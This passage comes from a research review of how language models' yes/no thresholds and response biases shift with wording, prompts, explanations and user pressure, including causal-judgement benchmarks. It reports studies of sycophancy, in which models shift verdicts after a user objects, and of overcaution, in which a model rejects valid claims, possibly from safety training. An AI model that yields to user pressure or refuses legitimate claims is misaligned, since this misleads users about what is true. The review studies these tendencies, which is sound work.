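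The same table allows a comparison with GPT-4 that doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. With four causal and two non-causal examples, text-davinci-003 had nearly the same threshold as GPT-4. GPT-4 accepted more of the causal pairs (94.7% against 92.8%) and fewer of the non-causal ones (58.6% against 61.8%). It was better on both counts, but the difference on causal pairs amounts to only about four pairs in GPT-4's sample.

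Rewording the question had mixed effects. Asking text-davinci-003 for a "one-step" relation raised c from −0.10 to +0.76 but barely changed d′. Asking whether one event could "give rise to" the other raised d′ from 1.12 to 1.42, as high as GPT-4's with the original question, so wording can matter as much as the choice of model.

### What moves a model's threshold

Different definitions of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Several studies from 2026 found that prompts often affect language models in much the same way.

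In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under 72 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. They counted a refusal as a yes, so refusing an unsafe request was a true positive. Average c was 0.30 when the prompt told models to put refusing first and 0.55 when it told them to put answering first, and every model had a lower c in the first case. Average d′ varied only between 2.25 and 2.46 across the eight types of prompt. More detailed instructions also made the models readier to refuse but did not reliably change d′.

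The results are more reliable for the ten open models, which received 850 requests each, than for GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which received at most 30 each. A small language model decided which responses were refusals. A person who checked 105 responses from the three larger models agreed with the automated six-category labels only 69% of the time.

Warning a model that one answer is risky can also move its threshold. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three simple tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, with at least 10,000 sentences per test. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became less likely to give whichever answer was risky, and its threshold, c, differed by more than 1.2 between the two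 warnings in every task. Discrimination was mostly stable, but d′ changed clearly in four of 27 comparisons, once by 41%.

Telling a model how common a category is has a similar effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Models trained only to predict text adjusted their answers to this figure less than an ideal judge would, while most of the versions further trained as assistants adjusted theirs more than an ideal judge would.

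A plausible explanation can make a model more willing to accept a claim. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, with or without an accompanying explanation. Plausible explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average, with no clear change in average d′. The models rejected about 42% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29% to 30% with one. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because they also accepted more of the right answers. Explanations taken from other questions made every model less willing to accept an answer, so the extra text alone did not cause the effect. In event causality identification, models often write an explanation before they answer, and it might persuade them in the same way, but the experiment tested only explanations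 supplied to the models.

Researchers can also shift the threshold inside a model. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether an action is warranted. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same mean class accuracy (65% and 64%) on a test of when to use a software tool. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often needlessly.

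Dong and colleagues then added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of five models as the models answered. In Mistral-Small-24B, this raised the share of cases where the model used the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered c from +0.39 to −0.13. Overall accuracy fell by three points. The researchers considered only strengths of the change that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so the experiment shows only that the threshold can move while discrimination stays roughly the same. In a separate experiment, training models on the correct answers to Dong and colleagues' questions improved discrimination and also moved the threshold.

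### When the distributions are not equally wide

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal widths directly. He put 8,000 factual questions to two versions of Llama-3-8B and to Mistral-7B, each at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its words), for a total of 168,000 trials. The two kinds of case were the model's right and wrong answers, and the evidence was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. He divided this measure into 20 bands to trace a whole curve for each condition.

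The spread of the evidence differed between right and wrong answers in all 42 conditions. At a standard temperature, the slope was between 0.54 and 0.84, which means the evidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. A plausible reason is that a model has learned some facts very well and others barely.

If causal judgements had a similar slope, d′ would depend on the threshold. Suppose the non-causal distribution peaks at 0 with a width of 1, and the causal one peaks at 1.5 with a width of 1.67, for a slope of 0.6. With a threshold of 1.5, a judge would accept 50% of the causal pairs and 7% of the others, and the formula would give a d′ of 1.5. With a threshold of 0, the same judge would accept 82% and 50%, and d′ would fall to 0.9. A leaning toward yes would then look partly like poor judgement, although d′ is meant to separate the two.

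A slope below 1 would widen GPT-4's lead over text-davinci-003, because GPT-4 leaned further toward yes. The two models would fall on the same curve only if the slope were about 1.4, and neither Cacioli's results nor the ten points for text-davinci-003 suggest a slope that steep.

Raising the temperature changed both discrimination and the threshold, although Cacioli had expected it to change only the threshold. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the curve rose by 7 to 15 points, and the threshold measure c became less negative. Accuracy fell, so the larger area did not come from greater knowledge. Higher temperatures changed which answers the models gave and spread out the probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate by this measure. Prompts asking for caution did not change the threshold alone either, since they barely changed c and slightly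 reduced discrimination.

In Cacioli's tests, answer probabilities separated correct answers well from random wrong ones, but in most conditions they hardly separated correct answers from the models' own wrong ones. This is because the probability of an answer partly measures how natural it sounds, and a model's own mistakes are fluent. His results come from small models judging facts, and the slopes for yes-or-no questions about causes could be quite different.

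### Constant answers and shifting thresholds

The formulas fail for a model that always gives the same answer, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also use, is to add 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the number of cases in each class before calculating the rates. This works well enough if only one rate is extreme. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted with Dr.ECI, said yes to every pair in EventStoryLine, the corrected d′ was −0.38, which would normally mean the model did worse than guessing. Here the value comes entirely from the data having more non-causal pairs than causal ones. Since the model gave the same answer every time, its answers don't show how well it can distinguish causal pairs from non-causal ones, and its d′ is unknown.

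The theory also assumes one threshold for all the questions, but the COPA results cast doubt on this. If the assumptions hold, the area under the curve predicts how often a judge picks the right option from two. For the four OpenAI models, the yes-or-no answers predict 87% to 90%, but their multiple-choice scores were 93% to 98%. One possible explanation is that some events make almost any proposed cause look plausible. In multiple choice, this helps both options equally and cancels out, but across separate yes-or-no questions it acts like a threshold that changes from one event to the next, which lowers d′. Unequal widths alone are a poor explanation, because a slope that raises the prediction for GPT-4 lowers it for text-davinci-002, which leaned toward no. A d′ from mixed yes-or-no questions can therefore understate how well a model compares two explanations of the same event.

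Thresholds can also vary between kinds of text, so a single c may hide opposite leanings, as a single CHR does for Qwen2.5-7B.

Applying a criterion from one test to another is harder still, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two kinds of case in a particular test. Dong and colleagues tried to fix the zero point by using a rule to calculate the strength of the evidence. For example, they asked models whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one, and scored each action by how much closer it would bring the room to normal. Of the 21 models whose thresholds they could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted.

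Even when measured separately from discrimination, a model's leaning toward yes or no didn't carry over reliably from one test to another. Among 18 models, the ranking by discrimination agreed with the ranking on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion, which measures the leaning, was unrelated to the criterion on three of those tests, and on the fourth the correlation depended on three models. Model size didn't determine the leaning either, because two releases of Mistral-Small-24B leaned in opposite directions. A yes-bias measured on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of the same bias on another.

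### Judgement that the answers don't show

A model that nearly always says yes may still distinguish real relations from false ones to some extent. Its yes-or-no answers would not show this, but the probabilities it assigns to yes and no might.

Laubrock calculated d′ from these probabilities by comparing how strongly a model preferred "AI" to "human" for each text. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the answers alone would have shown very little about its ability to distinguish them. He also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to distinguish AI text from human text using a model's internal activity. The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries.

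The models' own preferences were much worse and often reversed. After its training as an assistant, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles, so it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A bias toward one answer can't produce this result, because it shifts the preference for every text by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The model had information that could help separate human from AI texts, but it used that information in the wrong direction.

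The probes' success shows only that the information was available. Classifiers that counted words did at least as well. Probes trained on newspaper articles tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI-written ones as human, so a feature that indicates AI writing in one collection can indicate human writing in another. Training a model as an assistant lowered its discrimination by 0.34 on average in this task, but greatly improved several models' judgements of whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

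For causal questions, the same method could show whether Qwen2.5-1.5B's low d′ of 0.40 reflects weak evidence or a failure to use it. The published yes and no counts can't show this, or why a threshold is where it is. As Dong and colleagues point out, the criterion, c, combines every bias in the response. A model that needs little evidence to assert a cause can have the same c as a model that merely prefers the word "yes".

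## Is the model drawn to the word yes, to its place in the prompt, or to agreeing?

Gao and colleagues suspected that models assert causes too often because texts rarely deny them, or because "yes" is more common than "no" in the responses that people prefer. Asking a model whether two events are causally *unrelated* could distinguish these explanations. The model should tend to answer no if it over-asserts causes because it has read few denials, but yes if it has merely learned to favour "yes". Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhao and Yan can separate the two, because answering yes to their yes-or-no questions always meant asserting a cause.

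A model may answer yes because it favors the word itself, the first option listed, or agreement with the question. Prompts usually end with "answer yes or no", which puts yes first, and a yes also agrees with whatever the question proposes. Researchers can separate these three biases by reversing the question, printing "no" first, or using letters for the answers. If a model has no evidence either way about a pair of events, its answers to these versions would depend on which bias it has.

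| Drawn to | "Related? Yes or no" | "Unrelated? Yes or no" | "Unrelated? No or yes" | "Unrelated? A for no, B for yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting causes | yes | no | no | A |
| The word "yes" | yes | yes | yes | either |
| The first option | yes | yes | no | A |
| Agreeing with the question | yes | yes | yes | B |

On the usual question, in the first column, the four models look the same and would have the same class gap.

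### Simple inferences, asked both ways

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, researchers at Haverford College reversed questions about simple inferences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but the reverse doesn't follow. The researchers wrote 15 templates covering ten valid patterns and three invalid ones. They varied the names, the activity and the form of the question to generate 14,320 English prompts, which they put to 29 models.

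Each inference comes with a plain question ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the right answer. Yes is right for valid inferences with a plain question and invalid inferences with a negated one, and no is right for the other two groups. The researchers average a model's accuracy separately over the two groups where yes is right and the two where no is right. The difference between these averages is the model's answer bias, and the lower average is its *competence floor*. The floor is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 0.5 for a coin flip, and 1 for a perfect reasoner.

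Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of all the prompts right, but its floor was 0.095. It said yes to at least 84% of the prompts in every group, whether the question asked if the conclusion was true or if it was false. A readiness to accept inferences can't alone explain this, because it would have led the model to answer no when asked if the conclusion was false.

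The table gives the accuracies behind six of the floors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column uses plain questions only.

| Model | Valid, plain | Invalid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, negated | Floor | Plain floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | yes | no | no | yes | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.761 | 0.372 | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.994 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.491 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
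| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.762 | 0.248 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.620 | 0.224 | 0.518 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.467 | 0.986 | 0.699 | 0.081 | 0.274 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.030 | 0.160 | 0.878 | 0.095 | 0.030 |

### A low floor has more than one cause

The researchers conclude that most of these models answer from a fixed preference for yes or no. Claude Opus 4.7 is an exception, as its trouble is mostly with negation. With plain questions it did about equally well on valid and invalid inferences, so it showed almost no preference for either answer. Its floor is low because it got only a quarter of the negated invalid inferences right. A fixed preference for "no" would also have made it reject many valid inferences in plain questions, but it rejected only about a tenth.

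Opus's answers also changed with the form of the negation. The researchers compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that use the word "not", such as "Is it not correct that...?". The right answers were the same for both forms, but Opus said yes to 10% of the first kind and 66% of the second. Eleven of the 15 templates are valid, so its accuracy and share of yeses imply that it said yes to the "not" questions for about 81% of the valid inferences and 26% of the invalid ones. Most of those answers are wrong if the questions are read literally, but they are sensible replies to a speaker who wants agreement, as in "Isn't it correct that...?".

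Many other models had similar trouble. Average accuracy was 68% to 71% on every form of plain question, 49% to 58% on four of the negated forms, and only 29% on "Does it not follow that...?". Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on that last form than on the other negated forms. Reversing a question can therefore cause errors that a tester could mistake for a bias.

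As a check, the researchers recalculated the floor from plain questions alone. Ten models then scored above 0.5, and the new floors correlated strongly with the old ones (*r* = 0.90). This supports their claim about the weakest models, since Qwen3 0.6B accepts nearly every plain inference and Qwen3 4B rejects more than half of the valid ones. However, the results for some stronger models change. Opus, for example, rises from seventh to second, with a floor of 0.870.

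A model can also have a floor below 0.5 and still tell the cases apart. GPT-4's accuracies on EventStoryLine would give it a floor of 0.414, lower than a coin flip's, but it distinguished causal from non-causal pairs far better than chance.

The full floor also fails to reveal when a model endorses every conclusion, saying yes to all plain questions and no to all negated ones. Such a model would be right about every valid inference and wrong about every invalid one. Its answer bias would be zero and its floor 0.5, because reversing the question cancels a leaning toward the claim itself. Gemma 3 12B partly behaves this way. It endorsed 55% of the invalid conclusions when the question was plain and 78% when it was negated, yet its answer bias was only −0.02. A causal test that averages over reversed questions could miss over-assertion in the same way, so it should also report how often the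 model asserts a cause in each wording.

Content can matter as much as wording. One invalid pattern concludes that two things will probably both happen because each is probable on its own. Qwen3 14B always rejected this when the prompt described two people going to the same event, but only 4% of the time when it described one person attending an event and giving a presentation there. The logical form and the question are the same in both cases, so a fixed preference for "no" can't explain the difference. The conclusion probably seems reasonable in the second case because presenting and attending are linked, even though it is labeled invalid. Events in the same news story are often linked in a similar way.

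All these results come from quick answers. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, set OpenAI's GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and read only the first word of each answer. The same models might do much better if they could reason first.

### Separating the word from its position

Reversing the question shows that Qwen3 0.6B isn't simply endorsing conclusions, but it doesn't show whether the model favors the word "yes", the first option or agreeing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three tendencies in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang collected about 1.35 million answers under 23 model settings, using 20 moral dilemmas rather than questions about relations between events. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the test measures a model's consistency, not its correctness.

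For each dilemma, Huang picked one course of action and asked, in separate conversations, whether the model approved of it and whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when yes endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when no endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋.

Here *z* is the model's stance on the action, and *b* is its bias toward yes. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 80% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose?" 60% of the time. It endorses the action in 80% of its answers to the first question and 40% to the second, so *z* is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and *b* is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The model slightly favours the action and has a strong bias toward yes. If it had said yes to the second question only 20% of the time, *b* would be 0. A model that always says yes has a *b* of 1 and a *z* of 0, since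 its answers don't reveal its stance.

Huang then repeated both questions with "no" printed before "yes". Changing the order doesn't affect a pull toward the word, but it reverses the sign of a pull toward a position. Half the sum of the two values of *b* is therefore the pull of the word, and half their difference is the pull of the first position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had the largest overall pull, toward no. With "yes" printed first, *b* was −0.91, so its rates of saying yes to the two questions added up to only 9%, where a consistent model's would add up to 100%. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, because the model also favored the option printed last. With "no" printed first, the two pulls oppose each other, so *b* would be −0.49. About a fifth of the model's replies to these questions had no readable yes or no, so the sizes are less certain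 than the direction.

The word "yes" always affirms what the question proposes, so an apparent preference for the word could be a preference for affirming. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters and tested every combination of three factors: whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", whether A or B meant yes, and which letter came first. Across these eight versions, Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for affirming (+0.04), so its bias was toward particular words and positions rather than toward agreeing or disagreeing.

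### A model that passes the simple test

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning off, its *b* on the ordinary yes-or-no questions was −0.08, not clearly different from zero, so it would pass a test that only reverses the question. But when letters stood for the answers, it strongly preferred the affirmative one, at +0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. It affirmed about 71% of the time, although equal numbers of questions said "approve" and "oppose". The preference also appeared with numbers, symbols and words from other languages.

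Huang concludes that the simple test hides this preference. But a model that tends to affirm should also answer yes too often when the answers are words, and reversing the question would reveal this. Luna's near-zero result must mean either that a bias toward the word "no" cancelled its bias toward affirming, or that it favors affirming only when something other than the words "yes" and "no" stands for those answers. The yes-or-no questions can't show which explanation is correct.

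The preference also depends on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up with three of the models, Huang wrote each pair of questions about two opposite courses of action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and its yes-or-no answers now showed a pull toward "no" of −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's overall pull barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96, so its bias is much better established than Luna's.

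Swapping "approve" for "oppose" has a weakness, because someone who neither approves nor opposes can honestly say no to both. Huang argues that such neutrality isn't the main explanation, since 97.5% of the models' free-text answers chose one course or the other. Causal questions avoid the problem because a causal relation either holds or doesn't, but reversing a causal question usually requires a negation.

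The pulls were strongest on dilemmas where the model's own ratings were close to undecided, and they disappeared where its ratings clearly favored one side. A test with many easy items can therefore make a biased model look unbiased. Turning reasoning on moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the longest reasoning removed the pull of where "yes" appeared in the prompt, but not the pull of the word itself.

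### When someone disagrees with the model

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured the same quantity during a conversation, in some of the same models. A model judged a short moral story, then answered a second question, either "Was it wrong?" or "Was it acceptable?", with or without a user's objection in between.

Without an objection, the bias was at most 6.6 points in either direction. This is much smaller in size than the values of *b* on the dilemmas, where the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored −0.74 with "yes" printed first. This time the models could see their earlier verdict, which encourages consistency, and many of the stories were easy for them.

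A user's objection often changed a model's bias toward "yes" or "no". Huang and Zhang tried nine remarks on ten models and found a clear shift toward "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations and toward "yes" in nine. The largest shift, 26.4 points toward "no", occurred in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict. A bias measured with isolated questions may therefore not describe how the same model behaves in a conversation.

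They also explain why averaging over both versions of a question doesn't always remove the bias. Suppose a model is sure that an action was wrong, and a bias pulls its answers 20 points toward "no". Its yes answers to "Was it wrong?" fall from 100% to 80%, but its yes answers to "Was it acceptable?" are already at 0% and can't fall. Averaging the two questions makes the model look 90% sure instead of 100%, so half of the bias remains. The same would happen with a causal pair that a model judges with complete confidence.

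### Do models prefer "no"?

Two studies report a general preference for "no", so Sonnet 4.5's pull toward that answer isn't an isolated case. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each of about 7,600 questions came in five survey-style wordings. The neutral wording offered two named options, such as "Definition" or "Other". Of the other four, one asked whether the first option was right, one asked whether the model agreed that it was, one put this as "don't you agree", and one asked whether the model disagreed.

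In English, every model chose "no", the equivalent of the second option, 31% to 203% more often when the question became a plain yes-or-no question. The study also reports that four of the five models answered "no" more often to the "disagree" questions, where "no" means agreement, and therefore concludes that the models were biased toward the word itself. It found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

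The study's counts support a different conclusion. For the "disagree" questions, it compares the number of noes with the number of times the model picked the *second* option in the neutral wording. But a "no" to such a question endorses the *first* option, and all five models said no less often than they picked the first option in the neutral wording. The "agree" and "disagree" questions also form a reversed pair, so a consistent model should say yes to exactly one of them. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the first option or said yes in English. As with *b*, the last column is the sum of the two yes rates minus 100, calculated before rounding.

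| Model | Neutral: first option | Plain: yes | "Do you agree": yes | "Do you disagree": yes | Excess of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 59 | +26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 78 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 53 | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 92 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 57 | −2 |

Four of the five models said yes too often across the reversed pair, and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. This makes a general preference for "no" unlikely, but it isn't firm evidence of a preference for "yes", because some of the excess may come from confusion over "disagree", as with Opus and "not".

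The neutral wording is also a poor baseline. The first option was right for about half of the English questions, but the models chose it 52% to 88% of the time. Switching to yes-or-no questions partly corrected that excess. On the plain yes-or-no questions, Gemma 2 27B leaned toward yes, getting 96% of the yes items and 54% of the no items right, while GPT-4o leaned toward no, with 68% and 94%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 68% with the neutral wording to 81% with the yes-or-no questions.

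### Saying no when knowledge runs out

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) make a stronger case for a leaning toward "no" in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models factual questions in two forms, one requiring a yes or a no and the other a choice between two options with the same meanings. For each form, they calculated the class gap with its sign reversed. Their negative bias score is half the difference between the two results. If a model did 30 points better on the no items than on the yes items in the first form, and 10 points better in the second, its score would be 10. A positive score means that the yes-or-no form itself produces extra noes.

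Song and colleagues also tested beforehand whether each model had correct, incorrect, or no knowledge of the answer. The bias was strongest where the model had no knowledge. In those cases, the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the models were usually also more accurate on items whose correct answer was no. Larger models were not always less biased, since GPT-4o had a stronger bias than the much smaller Mistral-7B.

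Many of these noes seem to have meant "I don't know". When the prompt also allowed the answer "unanswerable", noes were more likely than yeses to change to it. For questions that Qwen2.5-7B lacked the knowledge to answer, about 94% of its noes changed, compared with 30% to 46% of its yeses. Supplying a relevant text reduced the bias, as one would expect if missing knowledge were part of the cause. Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the bias.

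### Noes about facts and yeses about causes

These findings can be consistent with models over-asserting causes if a model answers yes when it finds support for a claim and no when it finds none. It has little information to support a claim about an unfamiliar fact. But two events from the same news story share people, places and a sequence, so it can easily construct a reason why one led to the other. The invented conditions in the explanations that Gao and colleagues read look like such reasons.

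Some results on causal questions support this account. Text-davinci-002 leaned toward no on e-CARE, which requires specialist knowledge, and Qwen2.5-14B remarked on the limited context before it answered "non-causal". But no study has tested the account directly by varying how much a model knows about a pair of events while keeping the question the same. The account also doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-14B called the context limited when other models, given the same documents, leaned toward yes.

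A model can over-assert causal relations without preferring the word "yes". The smallest Llama 2 model in Joshi and colleagues' study usually inferred a cause from the order of events when it had to choose between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", neither of which contains the word. In other models the word may matter more. FLAN-T5-Large answered yes to nearly every pair after preference training, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so without any special training. Qwen3 0.6B, from the same company as Qwen2.5-1.5B, behaved similarly on the inference benchmark and also answered yes when the question was reversed. If Qwen2.5-1.5B does the same, it would also answer yes to "Are these events causally unrelated?", and its class gap of 84 points would reveal little about which events it treats as causes.

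## Do current models over-assert, or do some reject too much?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, some models assert causes that aren't there, some reject real ones, and many switch between the two depending on the text or the form of the question. Most of these studies tested older models. The newest models covered here, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, were tested on effects in data, not events in a text.

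### News stories of different lengths

Zhao, Li and colleagues compare EventStoryLine documents of different lengths and report both overall accuracy and the class gap. Half the pairs in each group are causal, so a model's accuracy on each kind of pair can be calculated from these two figures. Each cell below shows the percentage of causal pairs that a model accepted, then the percentage of non-causal pairs that it rejected.

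| Model | Under 300 words | 300–600 words | 600–1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73 / 69 | 80 / 60 | 88 / 41 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 43 / 85 | 65 / 71 | 72 / 63 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61 / 69 | 68 / 60 | 80 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 / 80 | 78 / 64 | 80 / 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 / 89 | 61 / 84 | 65 / 77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 76 / 40 | 77 / 35 | 76 / 31 |

GPT-3.5-turbo over-asserted causes at every document length, while Qwen2.5-14B under-asserted them. On short documents, the two models distinguished causal from non-causal pairs about equally well (d′ was roughly 1.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-14B), but Qwen2.5-14B had a much stricter threshold for answering yes. The next three models in the table shifted from a bias toward no to a bias toward yes as documents got longer.

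The retrained version of Qwen2.5-14B did worse than either of the models it was derived from. On short documents, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 83% of the causal pairs and rejected 53% of the others, for a d′ of about 1.0. The retrained model also leaned toward yes, but its d′ was only about 0.5, so it seems to have acquired DeepSeek-R1's bias without its ability to tell causal pairs from the others.

### Crowded texts and sparse ones

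A larger number of events in the document shifts the models toward no instead, as these class gaps in percentage points show.

| Model | Under 20 events | 20–40 events | 40–60 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +40.6 | +25.7 | +17.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | +3.3 | +12.3 | −30.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +19.3 | +15.1 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +24.2 | +19.3 | −14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −1.0 | −16.0 | −60.7 |
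| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | +41.4 | +34.0 | +27.9 |

Both trends may reflect event density, since the models lean further toward answering no as events per word increase. In the comparison by length, every document has 20 to 40 events, so the longer documents have fewer events per word. In the comparison by number of events, every document has 600 to 1,000 words, so the documents with more events are denser. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't analyse density, and their data can't show whether higher density makes models more cautious or makes causal pairs harder to recognise.

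Most of the models also leaned further toward no when more than 200 words separated the two events than when fewer than 50 did. Gao and colleagues had found the same tendency within single sentences.

Some of these differences may be noise. Each of the three comparisons includes pairs with the same specification. The documents have 600 to 1,000 words and 20 to 40 events, with half the pairs less than 50 words apart and half 50 to 200 words apart. A model should therefore have about the same gap in all three. Qwen2.5-14B does, at −12, −16 and −12 points. GPT-3.5-turbo's gaps are +47, +26 and +46, or +6, −32 and −23 with step-by-step prompting, so for that model the choice of pairs alone could produce a 20-point difference between two groups. The direction in which these two models lean is more reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo leaned toward yes in all nine groups, and Qwen2.5-14B leaned toward no in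 all nine, though once by only a point.

Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-14B's neglect to a lack of causal knowledge. People who read the same passages could judge the pairs correctly, while the model often responded that the context was limited. The researchers also added false statements to the prompt, such as that two events had no causal relationship when one had caused the other. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on causal pairs fell to as low as 1%. This is weak evidence of missing knowledge, because a model that had the knowledge but followed the prompt would give the same answers. Both GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-14B lost more accuracy on causal pairs than on non-causal ones, so the false statements were more effective at making them reject a real causal relationship than assert a false one.

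### Rating treatments that don't work

Carro and colleagues tested whether models infer a causal link from data that show none. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients who did or didn't receive a treatment and did or didn't recover. Recovery was equally common in both groups, so if 40% of the treated patients recovered, 40% of the untreated ones did too. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective), where the right answer was always 0.

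| Model | Mean rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Knowledge of real medicine doesn't explain these ratings. The models rated treatments with invented names, such as "Glimber medicine", and unnamed treatments slightly higher than established drugs such as paracetamol, which a model might reasonably call effective whatever the list of patients suggested.

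The experiment can't distinguish yes-bias from poor judgement because it included no treatment that worked. A model that rated everything at 50 without reading the data would look much like one that read the data and misjudged them. Because the right answer was always 0, models could err only upward, so any uncertainty counts as over-assertion. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme ratings, and they propose adding scenarios in which the treatment helps or harms. They also describe the scale as running from 1 to 100. If their prompts did the same, they would have discouraged models from answering 0.

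### Valid claims and invalid ones

*T³* (Chang, 2026) introduced a test that does include claims a model should accept. The test, now called CausalT3, has 454 short stories, each followed by a causal claim. In one story, patients who receive a drug die more often than others, but doctors mostly give it to the sickest patients, so the claim that the drug raises mortality is invalid. In another, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulfur ignites, so the claim that striking the match caused it to light is valid.

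Chang calls the true positive rate "Utility" and the true negative rate "Safety". These results are for the simplest of the test's three levels.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 68% |

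Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) expanded the test to 5,147 cases in *CausalT5k* and reprinted these figures. They describe this part as a balanced set of 100 items, which means 50 valid and 50 invalid claims. The sources differ on whether the Sonnet model was version 3.5 or 4.5.

Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 20 of the 50 valid claims and rejected 48 of the 50 invalid ones. With only 50 valid claims, the margin of error on its acceptance rate runs from about 27% to 55%, but even 55% is far below GPT-5.2's 90%. Haiku discriminated about as well as GPT-4 did on EventStoryLine, with a d′ of about 1.5 compared with 1.4, but their biases were similar in size and opposite in direction. Haiku's criterion was +1.0, toward rejecting claims, and GPT-4's was −0.9, toward accepting them. The tests are too different for a close comparison.

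Part of Haiku's apparent bias toward no may come from a stricter idea of what "caused" means. In its explanation of the match story, striking the match was necessary, but the claim was an oversimplification because the match also needed oxygen and still air. Almost no causal claim would meet that standard, since nearly every event depends on several conditions. Chang suspects that safety training made the model overcautious, but concedes that the results alone can't confirm this and that doing so would require access to how Anthropic trained it.

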